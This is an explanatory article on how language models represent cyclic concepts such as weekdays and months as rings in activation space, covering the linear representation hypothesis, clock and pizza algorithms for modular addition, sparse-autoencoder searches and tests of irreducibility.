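# Circular and periodic feature representations in language models

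## Features, activation space and arithmetic on a circle

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It processes the text as long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers study how those numbers encode what the text is about. Models can represent repeating concepts, such as weekdays and months, as circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange weekdays and months in calendar order around a ring, so that Sunday sits next to Monday and December next to January. Representations of numbers show related periodic patterns. This evidence comes from small models with openly released weights and may not apply to the much larger commercial systems of 2026.

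### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are often words but can be fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and a stack of layers then refines these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at other positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, through units called neurons.

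Neither part overwrites what is already there. Each computes something and adds it to a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes one layer's update as

x_new = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x)).

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. A vector of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and words such as direction, distance, line and circle mean the same there as they do on paper. Since the layers only ever add, each point is a sum of contributions, and much of interpretability consists of trying to take that sum apart. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes in its activations, in one or more dimensions: that a token names a weekday, for instance, or which weekday it names. (Some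 papers reserve the word for a single direction, which settles by definition a point that is in dispute.)

Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) and linear probes to study activations. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so researchers can plot activations along the top two or three. A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, or a few such sums, with weights that the researcher fits to predict some property of the input. Results depend heavily on which property the researcher picks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned from records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62 to 75% accurate at telling white stones from black, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "your" stones.

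A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two claims. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of an activation with a value from another run, or with a chosen value, and observes how the output changes.

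### One direction for each concept

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of a much simpler network, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction stands for gender. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues generalized the idea into the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. The further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the feature is present. One famous example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. When researchers amplified it, the model's output shifted towards the topic of the bridge. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation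 hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that a model's state at any moment is a sum of a small number of such representations. They dispute only the first. Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One solid counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features they claim are linear.

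Cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, are an obvious place to look for a counterexample. If the days sit on a line, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, all neighbouring days are 1 apart except Sunday and Monday, which are 6 apart, the largest distance on the line. Folding the line back on itself brings Sunday close to Monday, but it also places later days between earlier ones, so Sunday can end up as close to Tuesday as it is to Monday. Giving each day its own direction avoids both problems but loses the order, because every day is then equally far from every other.

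A circle has none of these defects. Number the days k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday and give day k the coordinates

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

On a circle, each day of the week is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, from the one before. If the radius is 1, all neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday, and the most distant pairs, such as Monday and Thursday, are 1.95 apart. This arrangement needs two dimensions.

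### Two meanings of "linear"

Whether a ring of weekdays contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, and for a while the field was unclear about this. The ring is non-linear if "linear" means one-dimensional, but linear if it means contained in a flat subspace of few dimensions, because a circle lies in a plane in activation space. Engels and colleagues use the one-dimensional meaning in their title, and they added a footnote explaining the distinction after an early version of their paper set off a discussion.

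The same discussion prompted a correction from Anthropic, where the 2022 formulation originated. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the older definition had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense. By his description, features are linear if they combine by addition and grow more intense when scaled up. He thinks linearity is much the deeper property, because most interpretability work can continue with small changes if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but much of it has to start again if features do not add and scale.

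Olah also argues that the earlier successes of probes are not evidence against rings, because a ray from the centre of the ring through Tuesday is an ordinary direction, which a probe for Tuesday will find. The ring is a family of such directions, and the harder problem is to explain why it should count as one two-dimensional feature rather than seven one-dimensional features that happen to be arranged in a circle. Olah tentatively suggested that continuity would be some evidence for a single feature, for example if a phrase like "midnight on Tuesday" landed between Tuesday and Wednesday.

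Whether a ring counts as a linear representation still depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues list the weekday and month rings among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. Yet the definition they propose in the same survey counts a feature as linearly represented whenever a linear map recovers its value to within a set tolerance, and it allows that value to be a vector. If the value is the pair of circle coordinates, a clean weekday ring meets this definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For rings, at least, writers can easily avoid the confusion by describing them as two-dimensional and flat, without using the word "linear".

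### Adding by rotating

A circle is also useful for arithmetic that wraps around. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, which mathematicians write as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). On a clock face, adding 3 means turning the hour hand three twelfths of a circle, and no extra step is needed when the hand passes 12.

Small networks have learned this circular arrangement on their own. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) only on addition modulo 53. Grokking is when a network first gets every training example right while failing on new ones, and only much later starts to generalise. Early in training, PCA of the vectors for the 53 numbers showed no structure. When the network reached perfect generalisation, the same plot showed a circle, but it didn't show how the network used that circle.

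In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and generalised after roughly 10,000 passes through those training pairs. Later authors call its procedure the clock algorithm, which works as follows.

1. The network maps each input number to a point on a circle, so that a becomes an angle with a cosine and a sine, and so does b.
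2. Attention and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products, using the identities cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a+b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The result is the point at the angle a + b.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(a+b−c). This is largest when c equals the sum, so the right answer gets the highest score.

The multiplication in step 2 is the hard part, because adding and rescaling cos a and cos b cannot produce their product.

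For example, if Monday is at 0°, "four days after Wednesday" starts at Wednesday's angle of 102.9° and adds a four-day turn of 205.7°. The sum is 308.6°, which is Sunday's angle. The cosine identity gives Sunday's first coordinate as (−0.22)(−0.90) − (0.97)(−0.43), or about 0.62. The last column of the table gives the score of each candidate from step 3.

| Day | Angle | Coordinates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
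| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | −0.22 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.90 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.22 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | 0.62 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | 1.00 |

If the starting day is Friday instead, the angles add up to 411.4°. That is one full turn plus 51.4°, so the answer is Tuesday. The procedure needs no separate step for passing the end of the week.

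The right answer scores well above the others when seven days share a circle, but with 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answer would score about 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues used five circles at once. Each step of 1 turns the point by 14/113 of a circle on one of them, by 35/113 on another, and by other amounts on the rest. The right answer scores highest on all five, while the wrong answers that come close differ from circle to circle, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. A sum of five such cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. The strongest evidence is that deleting the five frequencies brought performance down to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

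### The pizza variant

A network that represents numbers on a circle does not necessarily add them by rotating. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, the paper that named the clock algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. The other, whose attention was fixed to a constant, also put the numbers on circles but added them in another way.

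This second network took the average of the two input points, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. For inputs at angles a and b the average is

cos((a−b)/2) · (cos((a+b)/2), sin((a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore fall on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify that line or, in the paper's image, the pair of opposite slices around it. This takes an operation resembling an absolute value, which is easy for an MLP, and doesn't require multiplying one input directly by the other. The method fails when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because the factor cos((a−b)/2) is then zero and the average lands on the centre, which all the lines share. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With an odd number of points, no two are exactly opposite, but the line is still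 harder to identify for pairs that are nearly opposite. The average of Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for Monday and Tuesday.

This weakness showed when Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, and to 32.8% overall. Using three circles together, each failing for a different set of differences, raised accuracy to 91.4%. The clock network reached 100% with three circles. On each single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

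It is still debatable how deeply the two kinds of network differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features that combine through trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures.

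These toy results led researchers to expect that language models would also work out "four days after Wednesday" by rotation. This was reasonable but went somewhat beyond the evidence. The toy networks were trained only on modular addition, and Nanda's had to generalise over thousands of pairs. A language model learns from text of every kind, and it could memorise all 49 combinations of seven weekdays and seven offsets. The pizza result also means that even a perfect ring of weekdays in a model such as Llama would not show how the model does the sum.

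### Early hints in language models

Before 2024, a couple of findings hinted at circular representations in actual language models. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) studied the 1,024 learned vectors that GPT-2 uses to track word order. Each vector corresponds to a position in the text and is added to the vector of the token there. In GPT-2 small, three PCA directions captured 90% of the variation among these position vectors, which formed a helix when plotted along those directions. The helix was clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia checked. A helix seen from its end is a circle, and Yedidia wondered whether circular codes are especially easy for transformers to learn, but allowed that the resemblance to Nanda's result could be a coincidence. Engels and colleagues point out that these vectors encode a token's place in the sequence, not a concept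 from the text. Gibson (2025) also notes that modern models do not add position vectors in this way.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) came closer to calendar concepts by identifying attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". The researchers found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. To study the heads' input, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, they found ten features that track a token's place in its sequence modulo 10. The same feature was present for "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve". A linear probe fitted only on numerals also gave the right value for 94 of 102 other tokens, including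 days, months and letters.

Engels and colleagues count this among the hints of circular representation, but it is weak evidence. Gould and colleagues described ten separate directions and did not show that they lie in order around a circle. A period of ten also does not match a calendar of twelve months. Under the modulo-10 rule, December (month 12) shares a feature with February (month 2), whereas on a circle of months it would sit between November and January.

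## How the weekday and month rings were found

The early hints of circles came from researchers studying something else. Engels and colleagues instead searched two models for features with more than one dimension, without choosing the concepts in advance. They mainly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a slightly odd choice because researchers designed SAEs to break activations into single directions.

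### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE takes an activation x and produces an approximation x̂:

x̂ = D · ReLU(E · x).

E and D are matrices of learned numbers. E turns the activation into a long list of scores, one for each dictionary element, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. The columns of D are the dictionary elements themselves, so x̂ is a sum of elements, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise, over a large set of activations,

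‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero scores).

The first term penalises poor approximations, the second penalises approximations that need many elements, and λ sets the balance between them. The number of elements can't guide training because it jumps from one whole number to the next. In practice, researchers replace it with a smoother penalty on the scores.

The SAE dictionaries have many more elements than the activations have dimensions. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and Engels and colleagues trained one SAE with 65,536 elements for each of layers 8, 16 and 24, on more than a billion tokens. For GPT-2 small, they used existing SAEs by Joseph Bloom, with about 25,000 elements at layer 7.

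Suppose the activations contain a circle. An SAE with only two elements has to combine both of them for nearly every point. If the elements lie at 0° and 90°, reproducing the point at 45° takes both, each with a score of 0.71. A third element at 45° could reproduce that point by itself, with a lower sparsity penalty. The same is true around the whole circle, so training tends to fill it with elements even though two dimensions are enough to describe it. Engels and colleagues checked this on artificial data. With two elements, both were active for every point, while with ten, the elements spread out around the circle and only some were active for any one point.

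Elements that crowd around a circle resemble their neighbours. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Ten evenly spaced elements are 36° apart, which gives neighbours a similarity of 0.81. A ring should therefore leave a family of similar elements in the dictionary. (Olah's alternative, seven one-dimensional features in a circle, would leave the same family, so the search alone cannot rule it out.)

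### Searching the dictionary

The search has four steps.

1. Group the dictionary elements into clusters by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method that divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups, in this case 1,000. Mistral's dictionary was too large for this. There they linked each element to its two most similar elements, deleted every link with a similarity below 0.5, and counted each set of elements that still hung together as a cluster.
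2. Run many activations through the SAE and set the scores of all elements outside one cluster to zero. This rebuilds each activation from that cluster alone. Skip any activation for which no element in the cluster is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and plot them along pairs of the leading components.
4. Look for shapes, either by eye or with automatic scores.

The linking rule in step 1 can group a whole ring even though directions on its opposite sides are dissimilar. When seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, which is above the threshold of 0.5. Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90, but the rule still links them through Tuesday and Wednesday.

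Step 2 makes the ring visible because rebuilding the activations from one cluster removes nearly everything unrelated to the day of the week. Without it, the leading components of activations from ordinary text would reflect whatever varied most, which is unlikely to be the day of the week.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial ten-dimensional activations, where each point lay on one of two circles in separate planes. The method recovered both circles almost exactly. The test was easy because the two circles never appeared in the same activation and the researchers set the number of clusters to two. The search through language model activations was much messier and involved inspecting many plots.

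| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer searched | 7 | 8 |
| Dictionary elements | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Rings found | weekdays, months, years of the 20th century | weekdays, months |

In both models the weekdays and months appeared in calendar order. Visual inspection and the researchers' automatic irreducibility scores both supported the choice of the three GPT-2 clusters. For Mistral, the clustering results cover only layer 8, although the researchers had also trained SAEs at two later layers.

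Mistral's rings also included words that don't name a day or month. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons fell among the months, with "winter" between December and January. GPT-2's rings had nothing similar. These words make it harder to dismiss the rings as a by-product of short lists of names, because "winter" is not a month but still has a sensible place among them.

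The Mistral weekday cluster also still appeared after moderate changes to the settings. The number of neighbours per element hardly mattered, but the similarity threshold mattered more. A very low threshold merged all the elements into one cluster and a very high one left every element on its own, but the weekday cluster appeared over a reasonably wide range in between.

### Cones and ripples

The ring usually shows up in the second and third principal components of the rebuilt activations, not in the first two. The first component tracks intensity, meaning how strongly the cluster responds to a token. A simple model of the rebuilt activations shows how this happens. Let θ be the angle for the day, s the intensity and a a constant, and give each token the coordinates

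(s·a, s·cos θ, s·sin θ).

The first coordinate is a direction that all seven days share. Tokens with s = 1 lie on a circle of radius 1, and tokens with s = 0.5 lie on a circle half as wide and half as far from the origin. Engels and colleagues suggest picturing the overall shape as a stack of these circles, which forms a cone with its tip at the origin. The cone looks like the familiar ring when viewed along its axis.

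The same model explains why the ring is usually, but not always, in components 2 and 3. If all days are equally common, the variance is a² · Var(s) along the shared direction and half the average of s² along each of the two ring directions. Intensity is therefore the first component only if the days share a strong common direction (a large a) and the intensity s varies a lot.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, removed intensity from the Mistral data by rescaling every rebuilt activation to length 1. The ring then occupied the first two components, but it also rose and fell along the third, so the rings are not perfectly flat. The original two-dimensional plots did not show this.

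Modell and colleagues also suggest why the extra bends might help a model. Later layers mostly use weighted sums of activations. On a flat ring, any weighted sum is a single smooth wave around the week, which cannot be high on Saturday and Sunday and equally low on the other five days. A loop that bends through more dimensions allows more patterns like this. The explanation is plausible, but it does not show that Mistral uses the bends this way.

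The first component can encode something other than intensity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". The first component mostly encoded the clock time, and the ring of weekdays again appeared in the second and third components. The components that show a ring depend on what else varies in the input text.

### Why so few other shapes?

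Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,500 clusters and found only a handful of interpretable examples, nearly all about the calendar. They say they do not know why. They may have failed to recognise what some high-scoring clusters represented. Most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, so flat plots would miss them. The clustering may have been too weak, or there may not be many such features.

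Later work makes the last explanation less likely and the clustering more suspect. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues chose concepts in advance, wrote template sentences for each, and applied PCA to the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They found the weekday cycle and curved arrangements for colour, temperature and age. Such shapes are fairly easy to find when the concept is known in advance, but harder to find in an SAE without that knowledge.

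Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a curved shape.

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of elements spans the space that contains the whole shape, and the same elements are active for every point on it.
- **Shattering:** different elements cover different regions, with little overlap, so that one element might respond only to Tuesday.
- **Dilution:** many partly redundant elements overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

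They trained SAEs of five designs on the Llama activations, using 500 million tokens of text, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then rebuilt each shape from a growing number of elements. If the SAEs had captured the shapes, a weekday ring in a plane would have needed only about two or three elements. Instead, they found dilution, with reconstruction still improving well after the number of elements exceeded the number of dimensions each shape occupied. Individual elements specialised in individual weekdays, and the boundaries between their regions differed between SAE designs.

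SAEs do preserve these shapes, but split them across several elements. Anyone who inspects the elements one at a time will see a Tuesday detector and a Friday detector and have no reason to suspect a ring. Recovering the ring depends on how the elements are grouped, and Bhalla and colleagues criticise the use of cosine similarity for this. Two elements that together span a plane can be at right angles, and two that cover distant parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. Their proof that an SAE can capture a two-dimensional shape requires every pair of elements in the dictionary to have a similarity below one third. The linking rule for Mistral discarded everything below 0.5, so it would miss a ring captured under that condition.

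As an alternative, they group elements by when they are active. Their preferred method uses the Ising model from physics, which assigns each pair of elements a coupling. After allowing for how often each element is active and for the influence of the others, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that two elements belong to the same shape. Negative couplings count because detectors for different parts of one shape, such as Tuesday and Friday, should rarely be active at once. In a comparison on colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity both separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not.

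That comparison used only three elements per concept, which was a little unfair to the original method. Three elements spaced evenly around a ring have a cosine similarity of −0.5 to one another, so the chain-linking rule could never join them directly. It could join them through the elements in between, but the comparison left those out. Cosine similarity did find the weekday rings in GPT-2 and Mistral, so the criticism is better evidence that such a search will miss shapes than that the shapes it finds are false. Bhalla and colleagues' own method recovered temperature, colour and political bias without supervision, along with a new shape for uncertainty in scientific writing, but they describe this kind of regrouping as an unreliable workaround.

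### Finding the ring without an autoencoder

Several results show that the weekday and month rings are not artefacts of the SAE. Engels and colleagues applied PCA directly to activations from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the starting day or month, the top two components showed a ring at many layers, though not all. They also projected Mistral's activations on these prompts, which the SAE search had not used, onto the plane that the search had found at layer 8, and the weekdays formed a circle there too.

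Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each weekday over a set of template sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in each model. The curve is little evidence that the weekdays form a ring, because a closed curve can be drawn through seven points in calendar order wherever they are. The spacing is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, adjacent weekdays were 44° to 60° apart in the plane of the ring, compared with 51.4° for a perfectly even circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also fits closed curves to the weekday and month activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using sums such as "What is four days after Monday?".

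An informal replication, posted on a discussion forum in 2026, extended the weekday result to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. The author asked the model questions of the form "What day is k days after z?" and recorded the activation at the last token, at layer 20 of 26. The ring therefore represented the day the model was about to name, not the day in the question. The author then passed the activations through part of a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but has features that approximate what a model's MLPs compute. The days appeared in calendar order in both the raw activations and the transcoder features.

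The post at first presented the transcoder's ring as much cleaner than the one in the raw activations. An Anthropic researcher then pointed out that the raw activations share a large common component, which makes all seven days look alike, and most of the difference disappeared once the author subtracted the average. The reported gaps between neighbouring days are not much more even for the transcoder either. On an even ring, each gap would be 0.143 of the loop. The raw gaps ranged from 0.046 to 0.254 and the transcoder gaps from 0.088 to 0.280, and the transcoder gaps add up to 1.03 instead of 1. The transcoder features also come from the same activations, so they are not independent evidence, and the post is best read as finding the ring in one more small model.

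With one partial exception, these are all small open models of about eight billion parameters or fewer. Modell and colleagues sent all the dates from "1st January" to "31st December" to a commercial OpenAI model that converts text into vectors for search and similar uses, and the vectors formed a rough loop in date order. Because this kind of model does not write text, the result is weak evidence about the internals of a large chat model.

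### Why text alone predicts a ring

Since the ring appears in models with different designs and training, its origin may lie in something that they have in common. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that the origin is the text. They begin with word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that learns one fixed vector per word, using only how often words occur near each other. For words i and j the relevant quantity is roughly

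log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. It is positive for pairs that keep company more often than chance. Now make a 12-by-12 table of this quantity for the months, and suppose that each entry depends only on the interval between the two months, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Each row is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix.

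Word embeddings learn the leading eigenvectors of their co-occurrence table, the patterns that the table leaves unchanged except for a scale factor. Those of a circulant matrix are waves. To see this, write c(d) for the entry of two months that are d apart and multiply the table by the pattern cos(2πj/12). The result for month i is

Σ c(d) · cos(2π(i+d)/12) = [Σ c(d) · cos(2πd/12)] · cos(2πi/12),

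where the sums run over all twelve intervals d. The sine terms cancel because c is the same for d months ahead as for d months behind. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a constant. The matching sine wave has the same constant, so the two waves give month i the coordinates (cos 2πi/12, sin 2πi/12) on an equal scale, and that is a circle. Waves that repeat two or more times a year are eigenvectors too, but they are weaker when c falls off smoothly. If c drops by 40% with each month of separation, for instance, the scale factor is 2.09 for the yearly wave and 0.80 for the half-yearly one. PCA therefore shows the circle first, and the faster waves appear as ripples in later components. This may also be why the loops in Mistral weave through a third dimension.

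Karkada and colleagues found the predicted ring of months in word embeddings from English Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. In the embeddings, "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, while Gemma could distinguish the month from the verb using context. The ring survived even when they erased all the information about which months occur near each other. The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Their experiments did not cover weekdays, for which the same explanation is reasonable but less well tested.

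Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without a language model in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of a Wikipedia-based collection, then applied PCA to the twelve columns for the months and found a circle. A small autoencoder that had to compress the same records into 1,000 numbers also arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" pointing the same way as December. As they let the autoencoder use more numbers, the months moved towards separate directions at right angles and the ring faded. In this setting, the ring is an efficient way to fit correlated words into limited space.

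Prieto and colleagues contrast such rings with the circles in networks that learn modular addition, though the two can look the same on a plot. The training data for modular addition contain no correlations between the numbers that could produce a circle, and the network forms one because its calculation depends on it. Nanda and colleagues had found that removing the circular components nearly destroyed the network's accuracy.

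A model can therefore contain a ring that it never uses. Word embeddings have a ring of months even though they do no arithmetic, and GPT-2 has both the weekday and month rings but fails at calendar sums. Given their training text, one would expect Mistral and Llama to contain a ring whether or not they add days by moving around it.

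## Testing whether a ring is irreducibly two-dimensional

A two-dimensional plot doesn't show that the model has a two-dimensional feature, because any two properties can be plotted against each other. The weekday ring could be two simpler features plotted together, or seven, one for each day. Engels and colleagues wrote a definition to distinguish these cases and turned it into two scores computable for any set of activations.

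### When a feature comes apart

A feature here is a function that assigns a vector of d numbers to every input in some subset of text, and it is called active on that subset. For example, a function that maps integer tokens to their values is a one-dimensional feature active only on integers. The tests ignore inactive inputs because most text has nothing to do with weekdays, for instance, and would otherwise pile up at a single point.

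A feature f is reducible if some rotation R and some shift c turn its coordinates into two groups, a and b,

R·f + c = (a, b),

that meet at least one of two conditions. The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b).

It is a mixture if the inputs divide into two non-overlapping sets and b is always zero in one of them:

p(a, b) = w · p₁(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b).

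Here w is the share of inputs in the set where b is zero, and δ(b) fixes b at zero. If no rotation and shift satisfies either condition, the feature is irreducible.

The paper's example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place name. The two always occur together because every place has both, but the paper treats them as independent, separate features. In reality they are not quite independent, since a town at 42° south is almost certainly in Argentina, Chile, Tasmania or New Zealand. A Gaussian cloud of points is also separable, even when it stretches diagonally, because rotating the axes to line up with the stretch removes the correlation.

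A one-hot code for dog breeds is an example of a mixture. Each breed has its own coordinate, which is 1 for that breed and 0 for every other. A poodle is not also a beagle, so their coordinates are never active together.

Many researchers think that a model fits in far more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. Engels and colleagues use their definition to extend this hypothesis, replacing the single directions with small subspaces, one for each irreducible feature. They prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces that fit still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, although in their lower bound the exponent shrinks with the square of the largest feature's dimension. If that bound is close to the truth, a model has room for many rings but is also under strong pressure to use as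 few dimensions per feature as possible.

### Two scores

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the authors measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))].

Mutual information is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. It is zero when the parts are independent, so a low S means the feature is separable.

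In two dimensions, a single angle specifies the rotation. Engels and colleagues centre the points, rescale them to a standard size and sort them into a 40-by-40 grid. They compute the sum above from the share of points in each cell, repeat this for 1,000 angles, and keep the lowest value. These estimates tend to be too high when there are few points, so a rarely active cluster can look less separable than it is.

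The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin band around a line:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε · √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

The vector v and the number c define a line in the plane, and the maximum runs over all such lines. The square root is the typical distance of the points from the line. With ε = 0.1, the paper's value, a point counts as on the line if it is closer than a tenth of that distance. A high M means the feature is close to a mixture.

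In *Notes on Geometry Papers*, interpretability researcher Sheridan Feucht gives the example of a supposedly two-dimensional feature that uses only its first direction on 60% of tokens and only its second on the other 40%. Choosing the second direction as v gives exactly zero for 60% of the tokens, so the index is about 0.60.

The authors search for the best band with gradient descent, which improves v and c in small steps. A point is either inside a band or outside it, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they start with a soft-edged band and sharpen it over 10,000 steps. The search can miss the best band, in which case the reported index is too low.

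### A perfect heptagon

The scores of an ideal weekday ring can be calculated by hand from the formulas, though Engels and colleagues do not do this. The ideal ring consists of seven equally likely, noise-free points, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.

A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so it passes through at most two of the seven points. The band around the line is too narrow to include a third. The narrowest strip that holds three points is 0.38 wide. When the line is at distance h from the centre, the points' typical distance from it is √(½ + h²), which makes the band only about 0.22 wide where that strip lies. The mixture index is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29.

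A one-hot code for the same seven days scores far worse, with an index of 6/7, or 0.86, because each coordinate is zero on six of the seven days. A continuous circle of points scores about 0.22, slightly better than the heptagon.

For the separability index, consider what one coordinate reveals about the other. Seven equally likely days carry log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. At most angles every day has its own value on both axes, so either coordinate identifies the day and the mutual information is the full 2.81 bits. The exceptions are the angles at which an axis runs through one of the points. If that point is Monday, the coordinates along the axis are 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Six of the seven days now share their value with one other day, which costs one bit each time, so the mutual information falls to

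log₂ 7 − 6/7 = 1.95 bits.

The mutual information between the two coordinates can't fall below 1.95 bits. Pairs of days share a coordinate only along directions spaced 180°/7, or about 25.7°, apart. The two axes are 90° apart, which is not a multiple of that spacing, so the days never pair up on both axes at once.

This result depends on there being seven days in the week. Four seasons evenly spaced on a ring form a square, and when the axes are parallel to its sides, the two coordinates are independent and the index is zero. The two coordinates correspond to two yes-or-no facts that together determine the season, namely whether the days are longer than the nights (spring and summer) and whether they are getting longer (winter and spring). A ring of seasons could therefore look as good as the weekday ring on a plot and still be reducible.

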